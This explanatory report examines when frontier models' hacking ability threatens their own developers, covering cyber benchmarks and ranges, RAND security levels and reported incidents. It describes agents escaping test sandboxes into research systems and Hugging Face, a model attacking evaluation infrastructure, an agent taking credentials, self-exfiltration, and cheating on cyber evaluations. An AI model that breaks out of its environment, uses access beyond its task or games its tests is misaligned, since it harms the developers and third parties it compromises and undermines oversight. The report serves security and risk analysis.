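# When an AI model's hacking ability becomes a threat to its own developer

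## How a model's hacking ability can threaten the company that built it

Large AI models can find flaws in software and use them to break into computer networks, and during 2026 the strongest models became able to do this without human help. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on December 1 that two OpenAI models had taken over the institute's hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The network had stronger security controls than an earlier one the institute had used, and its builders had not deliberately left a way in. However, the conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9 noted in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that no security team was watching and that a setup error had given the model a head start.

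A company that trains a model with strong hacking skills is at risk before anyone outside the company can use it. The model runs on the company's own computers, often for weeks before release, and testers often switch off the filters that block hacking requests to see what it can do without them. The first well-defended network within its reach is therefore the company's own. A model with enough skill can get past the barriers between it and the rest of the company's systems. The question is how much skill that takes, and whether a developer can know before a model reaches that point. OpenAI passed that point in July 2026, when models in a hacking test got out of their test environment and into the company's research systems (OpenAI, *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026).

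### Some terms

*Vulnerability discovery* means finding a flaw in software that an attacker could use, such as a login page that still accepts the password of a closed account. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses a flaw to gain access or control. In ExploitBench, a public test, models build exploits that could let a malicious website take over a visitor's browser, according to *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and that has no fix yet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices during testing by the security firm Irregular.

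In a *capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge*, the solver has to break into software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running in July 2026, has 898 tasks of roughly this kind. A *cyber range* is a simulated computer network on which an attacker can try a complete attack. One example is the institute's Zero Energy. The Last Ones, an easier range, simulates a small company with weak defences.

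A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program away from other systems and the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, such as editing a PowerPoint file. *Research infrastructure* is the clusters, shared services and credentials that a developer uses to train and test models, including any internal store of software packages that the sandboxes draw on. It excludes customer products such as ChatGPT.

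*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites an estimate that GPT-4's weights take up terabytes. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, while RAND put the cost of running a copy at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a short piece of text).

### The crossover

The *crossover* is the point at which a model's hacking ability exceeds what its developer's security can withstand. It depends on offensive ability and defensive strength, neither of which is a single number. A developer can reach it by training a model that is better at hacking, or by letting a security control lapse while the model stays the same.

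In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the model averaged 100% on individual challenges in simulated network attack and 100% in vulnerability research and exploitation. It scored 52% on evasion, the skill of staying unnoticed, one percentage point above GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also found that the model's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets. These figures suggest that the model is a greater threat to a developer that relies on keeping intruders out than to one that relies on catching them, though average scores on test challenges are a rough guide to either risk. Epoch AI merges several cyber tests into one index, which is useful for seeing the trend, and GPT-5.6 Sol stood well above that trend. But a security team can't use the index to tell which of its controls will fail.

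Defence is even harder to rate on a scale. RAND's five security levels rate the strength of attacker that a developer's weight protections can withstand, but a company may guard its weights well and its test clusters badly. The state of a defence also changes from week to week. According to OpenAI's technical report, one misconfiguration can undo an otherwise perfectly configured environment, and such gaps often come from several unrelated changes made over days or weeks. A defence's strength also depends on the kind of attacker it was built to stop. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI agents (models that use tools to carry out many steps) can run thousands of probes in parallel without tiring, but cannot follow an employee through a locked door or plug in a USB stick. Guards and badge readers, which help a lot against human spies, therefore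 add very little protection against AI agents.

A developer therefore doesn't become vulnerable to its own model all at once. Some assets are harder to compromise than others, and a model may be able to take over a test cluster long before it could reach the weights. There is some evidence that research systems are among the more weakly defended. GPT-5.6 Sol did not solve Zero Energy in any attempt, yet an internal research model that OpenAI calls comparable in scale carried out much of the July compromise. This comparison is loose, because models of similar scale can differ in skill and the research model was probably the better hacker.

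The point at which a model can defeat its own developer's security differs from the danger thresholds that developers publish. In an August 2026 post on critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI described its "Critical" threshold by what a model can do to hardened systems in general. A model could fall short of that threshold and still be able to defeat the security of the cluster it runs on.

### Three routes to harm

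An outsider can steal the model. Much of the early security work on AI developers concerned this case, and RAND confined its 2024 study to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, argued that unreleased models are the most valuable target, because a rival state could use them in its own cyber operations and AI research. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), think an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder. This is compatible with the article's claim, which concerns how valuable the model is rather than how hard it is to steal. Hacking ability makes a model more valuable to a thief, because anyone who holds the weights can run it without filters.

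In a **directed attack**, a person turns the model on its developer. The attacker might be an employee who wants more reach or deniability, or an outsider who plants instructions in material that an agent will read (prompt injection). Gekker and colleagues stress that such an attacker gains a lot, because the agent is already inside the network and sometimes has broad permissions. Employees may also have access to what Delaney and colleagues call helpful-only variants, which lack the public product's safety filters.

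**Undirected attack.** A model running as an agent can attack the developer's systems without anyone telling it to. The crossover matters most in this case because the attack doesn't require a thief or malicious insider, only a model with enough skill and some reason to look for weaknesses.

A model's reason for attacking a system can be mundane. The AI Security Institute once accidentally gave a model an impossible challenge, and the model tried to get into the evaluation infrastructure instead, which set off a security alert. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) describes a case at Xbow, whose agents probe clients' systems with permission. Staff forgot to switch on the guardrails for a lab test, and the agent broke into a system, took credentials and used them to look through the target's Slack workspace and cloud accounts. Neither published account suggests that the model had any plan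 beyond its task.

Existing security law and practice can already accommodate this kind of harm. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), note that the US government's definition of insider risk covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly". The definition depends on authorised access and a damaging action. Their memo concerns models inside government agencies, but a developer's own agents fit the description at least as well. However, Gekker and colleagues observe that agents get broad access, as employees do, and can act at a scale that security teams normally expect only from outsiders, so methods that rely on people monitoring other people may not keep up.

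The evaluation group METR used a scheme from criminal investigation in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examines whether AI companies' own agents could have launched a "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without people knowing about it or allowing it. METR considered the agents' means, their motive and their opportunity. The crossover concerns only the means, which is offensive ability, and the opportunity, which is weak security. It leaves out motive because a person supplies that in a directed attack. A developer past the crossover therefore can't rely on the model's good behaviour alone. It also has to trust everyone who can give the model instructions, including people who do so without the developer's knowledge. In their discussion of threat modelling for AI systems that attack their own host infrastructure, Gekker and colleagues deal mainly with directed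 attacks, but they expect the vast majority of work on these to help also against a model that starts attacking unprompted.

The worst outcome of an undirected attack is theft, in which the model copies its own weights to a computer that the developer does not control.

### Why the developer is exposed first

A developer has its model before anyone else does. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, used an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing the model on April 7. Delaney and colleagues put the gap at about six months for GPT-4. Some models stay internal, and the one that drove the July compromise was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Epoch AI credits the strongest models, which so far have gone mainly to defenders, with a large rise in the number of serious software flaws found and fixed. Some of those fixes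 reach the rest of the world before it faces a comparable attacker, but the developer runs the new model while the flaws are still open in its own software.

OpenAI runs ExploitGym without the classifiers that would block high-risk hacking in its products, since a score with them on would measure the classifiers. Developers need this *safeguards-off testing* because they have to know a model's underlying ability to decide what protection the public version needs. But it also exposes the company's research network to the most dangerous version of the model, which ordinary customers don't encounter.

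The risk also grows with the number of attempts. Suppose a single run has one chance in a thousand of getting past some control. Over 2,000 independent runs, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Real runs are not independent. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same places, which lowers the chance. It rises if the runs can share information and build on what the others have found. OpenAI's agents found a way to do this in 2026, and the company concluded that pooling their work made them far more capable than any one agent might be alone.

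A shared internal service connected the tests. Each test had its own container (a sealed-off computing environment), but many containers fetched software packages through the same internal store, using the same credential. OpenAI had set this up partly for security, so that containers would not have to contact public package sites directly. A developer with thousands of experiments to run will always want services like this, and each one connects tests that are otherwise separate.

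Delaney and colleagues list training infrastructure, safety evaluation pipelines, model weights, security controls and proprietary code among the systems that internal models and their users can often reach. At OpenAI, agents that took over one research cluster gained access to tokens for the company's cloud secrets store, its identity system and a platform for building software. An attacker starting from the public internet would normally have to get through several layers of security to gain similar access.

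The developer does have advantages that other targets lack. It can switch the model off, and it has no paying customers on its research machines whose privacy it must respect. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the absence of customers makes it practical to use some protections that a commercial cloud could not adopt, such as inspecting all the traffic inside a data centre.

### Early statements of the worry

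People in the field described this danger while models were still poor hackers. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al.) listed dangerous capabilities that developers should test for. These included finding vulnerabilities in hardware, software and data, and breaking out of the model's local environment, either by exploiting a flaw in the underlying system or by persuading or bribing an engineer to help.

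Two months later Jan Leike, who then co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control superhuman AI, raised the matter in an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). Leike wanted AI systems to take over most AI safety research. He named *self-exfiltration*, a model's ability to break the security precautions, reach its own weights and copy them elsewhere, as a key ability to measure before trusting AI systems with that work.

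Leike's essay of the same year, *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability*, comes close to defining the point at which a model's hacking ability threatens its developer. It distinguishes a model stealing its own weights from outsiders stealing them, and argues that developers should track a model's abilities relative to the security of its weights. Leike wanted tests of whether the model could persuade the lab's real engineers and find bugs in the software that protects its actual servers, because a general hacking score would not be enough. Once a model could exfiltrate itself, Leike argued, the developer would have to prove that it would not seriously try.

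Leike was writing about the future. He listed several dangerous skills, including finding and exploiting security flaws, and wrote that the best models were "still pretty bad at this". He did not say when that would change, and hoped that researchers could learn to predict it before training each model.

One part of the essay has held up less well. Leike proposed, as a rule of thumb, that a developer controls a model as long as the model runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can then stop it after noticing harm. In July 2026 the models were running on OpenAI's servers when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI stopped them once it noticed, but by then Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion.

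Even in July 2026, not everyone considered this danger a top priority. *AI Security Priorities*, published that month by Gekker and colleagues, drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank what the field should work on. Threat modelling of AI systems that attack their own host infrastructure ranked fifth for cost-effectiveness but was not among the ten most important.

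## What hacking tests say about the strongest models

Testers measure a model's hacking ability on substitutes for real targets, ranging from small puzzles to simulated company networks. A developer that wants to know whether its next model could defeat the company's own security has to infer the answer from these tests. The reliability of that inference depends on what the testers gave the model, what they counted as success and what they left out.

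### Capture-the-flag challenges

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has 95 capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges at four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, while the "expert" ones typically require ten or more years of experience. The model gets access to a small target system and succeeds if it retrieves the flag. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the harder challenges cover exploit development, attacks on encryption and reverse engineering (working out what a program does from its compiled form).

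AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on an average of 68.6% of attempts at that level and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 71.4%, while the slightly older GPT-5.4 managed 52.4%. The difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 is within the margin of error, and AISI's first report on Mythos Preview gave its success rate as 73%, which would put it ahead of GPT-5.5.

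The easier levels no longer distinguish strong models from one another. GPT-5.5 scored 99% on the level just below expert, and every leading model had been solving all the basic tasks since at least February 2026.

CTF challenges test one skill at a time, whereas an attack on a company can take dozens of steps across many machines. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, did on both CTF challenges and a long simulated attack. On the challenges, it did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. On the simulated attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, but the result is consistent with a model having the individual skills without being able to combine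 them.

### Building an exploit from a known flaw

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) uses flaws that people or automated tools have already found in real software. The agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It must build an exploit that runs code without permission, and prove that the exploit works by retrieving a flag it couldn't otherwise reach. A second AI agent, acting as judge, then reads the record of the attempt to check that the exploit relied on the assigned flaw. To test the judging, human experts labelled 58 attempts. One judge model agreed with them on every attempt, and another disagreed on two.

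Of the 898 tasks, 520 come from ordinary programs, 185 from the JavaScript engine in Chromium-based browsers, and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most cloud servers. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 (17%) and GPT-5.5 for 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and no other model succeeded on more than 15. On the kernel tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 22 times, Mythos Preview 12 times, and no other model more than once. The kernel results are particularly relevant to a developer because containers on one machine usually share a kernel, and a flaw there can undo the separation between them.

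Wang and colleagues obtained these totals with standard protections switched off. When they turned the protections on and reran the tasks that each model had solved, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. These protections therefore stopped most of the exploits, but a network has to withstand the rest too.

The totals also leave out some successful hacking. Mythos Preview captured 69 more flags, and GPT-5.5 captured 90 more, by using a flaw other than the assigned one. Wang and colleagues exclude these flags to compare models on the same flaw. A developer worried about its own systems should count them, since it makes no difference to the victim which flaw the attacker used. With them included, the two models are nearly level, with 226 flags for Mythos Preview and 210 for GPT-5.5.

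Newer models do much better. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. This would be about 380 tasks if OpenAI ran the full set, more than twice Mythos Preview's total, although OpenAI may have allowed more time per task. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, the public test of browser exploits, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The drop may be partly because the newer flaws are harder and partly because the model's training data included public discussion of the older ones, in which case the 39% is the better guide to how it would do against up-to-date software.

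In ExploitGym, the testers supply the flaw, so the tasks don't test whether an agent can find it. None of the targets run Windows, iOS or Android. Not every task has a known working solution, so some may be impossible.

### Finding unknown flaws in current products

In Irregular's FrontierCyber test, the model gets a current off-the-shelf product and a security objective that the testers can verify. The testers don't plant a weakness in the product or tell the model how to reach the objective. Success may require a zero-day, though on some challenges the model can use a publicly known flaw that a realistic configuration leaves open.

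GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), against 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular groups the challenges by how hard it predicted they would be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty predictions don't match the results very well. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard than on Easy. A developer could make a similar mistake by assuming its systems are safe because they look difficult to attack.

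The individual flaws are probably more informative to a developer than the percentages. GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had not identified. One of them, in a widely used open-source database, let anyone with network access to a vulnerable server run commands on it, and it affected even the latest release at the time. A developer using that database would have had the same flaw in its own network during the test.

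Other findings were less serious. GPT-6 Astra also broke into a common browser's JavaScript engine, but the testers had disabled the browser's sandbox, so a full attack on an ordinary user would have needed another flaw.

A FrontierCyber challenge targets one product and doesn't require the model to cross a whole network. Irregular tests longer operations separately in CyScenarioBench, where GPT-6 Astra averaged a 59% success rate and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27%.

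### Attacking a simulated network

Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry an attack through many steps. AISI's range The Last Ones has 32 steps across about 20 machines in four sections of a simulated company network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network but no login credentials, and has to reach a protected database along a route the designers built in. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps per run, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

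Cooling Tower, another AISI range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model completed it in May.

| Range | Model | Successful runs | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Spring |
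| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, later figure | 3 of 10 | May |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | December |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December |

Ten runs are too few to rank models that score close together. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65% (a 95% confidence interval), so the spring results don't show whether Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 was the better attacker. The Zero Energy results are much more conclusive, because GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which would happen less than one time in twenty if its true success rate on that range were below 78%. An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

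Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. The network has separate zones for corporate systems, management and research. The model had to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research zone, and the testers told it only that objective.

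GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI says both models did "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses and building their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. Thesis9 notes that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to stay challenging for some time. The models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI says the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", its top category for cyber risk.

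The test had several weaknesses as a simulation of a real company. One was a setup error that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the outside. This is a serious problem for judging whether an outsider could get in, but it matters much less for judging the threat from an AI developer's own agent, which starts inside the network.

The lack of cloud systems is a bigger problem. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on its own machines, with no cloud accounts or real users. Zorz quotes AISI's view that such a network is unusual today. OpenAI's sandboxes run in the cloud, so success on Zero Energy is weak evidence that a model could get past some of the controls that would matter there. AISI also had to turn off one group of Windows protections because they worked badly in a simulated environment, and the systems lacked security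 updates from September 2026 onwards.

The lack of defenders probably matters most. The machines had only automated protection. On a live network, a competent security team would have a lot of time to notice a model that spent 15 hours probing.

### How fast the scores are rising

AISI tracks progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a human expert. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that resemble AISI's CTF tasks and take an expert 16 minutes.

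In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second.

The shorter estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. Other groups have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, worked with ten professional security experts and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. METR's results for software engineering, a broader skill, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

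Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than AISI's trend predicted, and AISI said in May that it couldn't yet tell whether this was a one-off jump or a new, faster trend. AISI's more recent *More compute, more capability* looks at models released over the preceding year and finds that the trend depends on how much computation each attempt may use. Raising the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million made the trend about 60% steeper. Applying the same correction to the 4.7-month figure would give a doubling time of roughly three months, though the conversion is imprecise because the two trends cover different sets of models.

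AISI's CTF tasks can't establish the current rate. The longest takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the lower token limit, so a model twice as good would get the same score on them. AISI had also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. After the Zero Energy result, AISI had no new doubling time, but according to Thesis9 it had repeatedly raised its forecasts during the year and saw no evidence of a slowdown.

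### Why larger budgets raise scores

An agent uses tokens for everything it does, including reasoning, issuing commands and reading the results. A test usually limits these tokens, and a run that reaches the limit ends as a failure. With a higher limit, the agent can continue a single attempt for longer and correct its mistakes. Testers can also use the extra tokens for several fresh attempts.

Low token limits affect the longest tasks first. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens, and models solved around 8% of AISI's CTF tasks only when the limit was 10 million tokens or more. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

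Extra computation helps with hacking more than with some other tasks, probably because an agent can check whether its exploit runs and try again if it doesn't. On a healthcare benchmark, where such feedback is weak, AISI found that every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

Newer models also make better use of the extra budget. Wang and colleagues let two models run for six hours on each ExploitGym task. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still solving more tasks well after the two-hour limit of the main experiment. A low limit can therefore hide the difference between an old model and a much more dangerous new one. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, had already concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

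These budgets are small by a developer's standards. A run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. If a developer caps its hacking tests at a few million tokens but lets agents work for days on its research cluster, it has tested a much weaker system than the one it is running.

### One success in several attempts

Testers often report the average success rate per run, but a developer that runs a model many times may care more about whether any run succeeds. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a standard measure of this, pass@k, which is the proportion of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

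Suppose a model has a 30% chance of success per run, as Mythos Preview's first result on The Last Ones suggests. If five runs are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance of at least one success is about 83%. A model that looks fairly unreliable on a single run can therefore look very dangerous over five. Irregular's results show a similar gap for GPT-6 Astra, which averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench but succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios.

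The 83% depends on the runs being independent, meaning that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. This often won't hold when the developer is unsure how good its defences are. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that the model can never beat its network and a 50% chance that the model beats it 60% of the time. A single run still has a 30% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is only 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or about 49%, because in half the cases more attempts don't help.

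The figure falls further if a failed attempt sets off an alarm and the security team shuts the model down before it can try again. In a test without defenders, the model can make all its attempts without being shut down.

### From a score to a threat

A low score can mean that the testers did not bring out the model's full ability. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consulting firm tested the models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished. An inexpensive harness, the software that connects a model to its tools and organises its work, then closed the gap between Mythos and the others. A developer that relied on the first ranking would have greatly underestimated the other 17 models' ability to attack.

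Models can also score badly for reasons that have little to do with skill. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, solved 15. Records of Opus 4.7's attempts show that it often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was not exploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds even with the external filters off. An agent that refuses or gives up in a test might not do so under a different prompt, so a developer can't treat these failures as protection. Nor can it rely on GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy, since AISI notes that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

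AISI therefore describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". They are a floor for what the models can do on that range, but not necessarily for what they can do against a real company, because the range was easier in some respects. Most clearly, it had no active defenders, a limitation of all AISI's published range results. On The Last Ones, models weren't penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. Given GPT-6 Astra's middling score on Irregular's evasion challenges, a watchful security team might stop many attacks that succeed on a range without defenders, but no published range result yet shows how many.

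Tests with the safeguards off also overstate what ordinary customers could do with a model. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's default filters, the filters blocked all of GPT-5.5's attempts to build an exploit, usually before the agent had used any tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests in the company's tests of attempts to get round safety training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the score with safeguards off is the relevant one for a developer's own exposure.

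Cheating makes test results harder to interpret. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer in a badly protected file gets credit for a skill it hasn't shown. But if it gets the answer by breaking into a system outside the exercise, it has shown the ability that threatens a developer, and discarding the run would understate the danger. Testers therefore have to review what the model did as well as count the flags it captured.

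The most useful range for a developer would put the model inside a network like the developer's own, with a security team that responds to attacks. AISI has announced part of this. The next version of Zero Energy will test an attacker who starts outside the network separately from one who already has a foothold, and AISI has said it is also adding active defences to its ranges.

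## How secure AI developers are, and how this is judged

The public knows far less about AI developers' security than about their models' hacking ability. Companies keep the details private, partly because a list of weak points would help attackers. Most public discussion therefore relies on informed people's judgements of where each company falls on a five-level scale that RAND, a US research institute, published in 2024.

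### RAND's five levels

RAND based its scale on five kinds of hacking operation, each with a rough budget, and defined each security level as the protection that would probably stop one of them.

| Level | Operation it should stop | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
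| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | Up to $1 billion |

The "cyber-capable institutions" are mostly the intelligence and military agencies of powerful states. RAND defines the higher security levels more cautiously. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of models that companies use internally, uses RAND's wording to describe an SL3 system as one that can "likely thwart" its attackers and an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

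The lower levels mostly require ordinary good practice, such as two-step login and limits on who can read sensitive files. RAND's near-term advice to AI developers went further, telling them to keep the weights on a small number of closely monitored machines, cut the number of people with access, start a programme against insider threats and hire outside experts to attack their systems. SL4 includes binary allowlisting, which lets a machine run only pre-approved programs, and hardware-enforced limits on outgoing data. For protection against the strongest states, RAND wanted work to begin on completely isolated networks for training and research.

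Limits on the rate of outgoing data protect model weights well because the weights are so large. Copying one terabyte of weights over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second takes more than nine days, which gives a security team time to notice. The same limit doesn't protect a password or an access token, which an attacker can send out in a fraction of a second.

RAND counted 38 distinct ways to steal model weights, and an attacker needs only one to succeed. A company can therefore meet most of the requirements for SL4 and still be easy to steal from through a badly protected supplier. The single level given to a whole company can vary a lot depending on whether it describes the company's typical protection or its weakest.

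### Where the leading developers stand

Outside estimates in 2026 put the leading companies at about SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls the security of frontier AI companies "broadly equivalent" to that level. Faisal (2026) reported in the Financial Times on December 4 that two unnamed people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 (*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, who used to work at the White House National Security Council and has looked into both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at that level. If this is right, their defences can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop hackers working for a government.

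The rating comes from unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. Anthropic objected that RAND made its assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the rating's precision, since an outsider can't see every control or check that the controls a company describes are switched on. But the true level isn't necessarily higher, because outsiders miss mistakes as well as protections.

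Anthropic's own account is not much more favourable. According to Faisal, the company said in an August 2026 risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who chain new zero-days, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer meets that bar. A company has little reason to understate its own security, so this admission is probably better evidence about Anthropic than the anonymous rating is. It is weaker evidence about other developers, whose systems Anthropic can't inspect.

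If a developer doesn't expect its safeguards to stop people who can chain zero-days through a defended network, it has no good reason to expect them to stop one of its own models that can do the same. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both found several zero-days in Irregular's tests, though finding them one at a time in separate products is easier than chaining them through a defended network.

Anthropic has introduced some protections from a higher security level. Its February 2026 risk report describes binary allowlisting and limits on outgoing data, although *Closing the AI Security Gap* points out that these limits operate at the network level, whereas SL4 requires hardware to enforce them. The essay also reports some evidence that OpenAI may be taking similar steps, though less detail is public.

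Known lapses give a rougher indication of how secure developers are. According to The Cipher Brief, a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system exposed details of how its AI systems were designed, and a former Google employee was charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets. In March 2026, a misconfigured content management system at Anthropic revealed information about Claude Mythos Preview before its planned announcement. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. None of these cases is a known theft of model weights, and a few publicised lapses aren't enough to place a company on a security scale. But they suggest that attackers may not always need a sophisticated exploit, because companies sometimes leave systems or information exposed by mistake.

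### The reported access to Mythos Preview

The lapse most relevant to the supply chain came in April 2026, when a small group from a private online forum reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous for general release and offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could test and secure their own systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group got in on the day Anthropic announced this limited release. It used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. It also used details from a data breach at Mercor, an AI recruiting and training startup, to locate the model.

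Bloomberg first reported the story two weeks later, citing a person familiar with the matter. It had also seen screenshots and a live demonstration. The person said the group had used the model regularly but avoided hacking tasks, reportedly to escape detection, and also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems.

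On this account, the group used a contractor's login to gain access to the model, so it needed little hacking ability of its own. Nobody stole the weights or broke through Anthropic's own defences, but being able to use the model is what someone would need in order to direct it at a target. A rating of how well the company protects its weights could therefore have been accurate without helping anyone foresee the event.

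The case also shows that measuring a model's ability can weaken security. The contractor had access because Anthropic wanted outside evaluation, and the limited release extended access to eight named companies and about 40 other organisations. Outside testing makes a developer more likely to learn what its model can do before something goes wrong. But each tester needs accounts, and the developer only partly controls how well testers protect them.

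### When the attacker starts inside

RAND's scale includes insiders at SL3, alongside criminal gangs, but it ranks attackers on the assumption that skill and money mostly go together. An AI agent working inside a developer's network doesn't fit neatly at any level. It can have the access of a disgruntled employee, who typically has limited skill and time, and some of the skill of a state hacking agency, which usually has to break in first.

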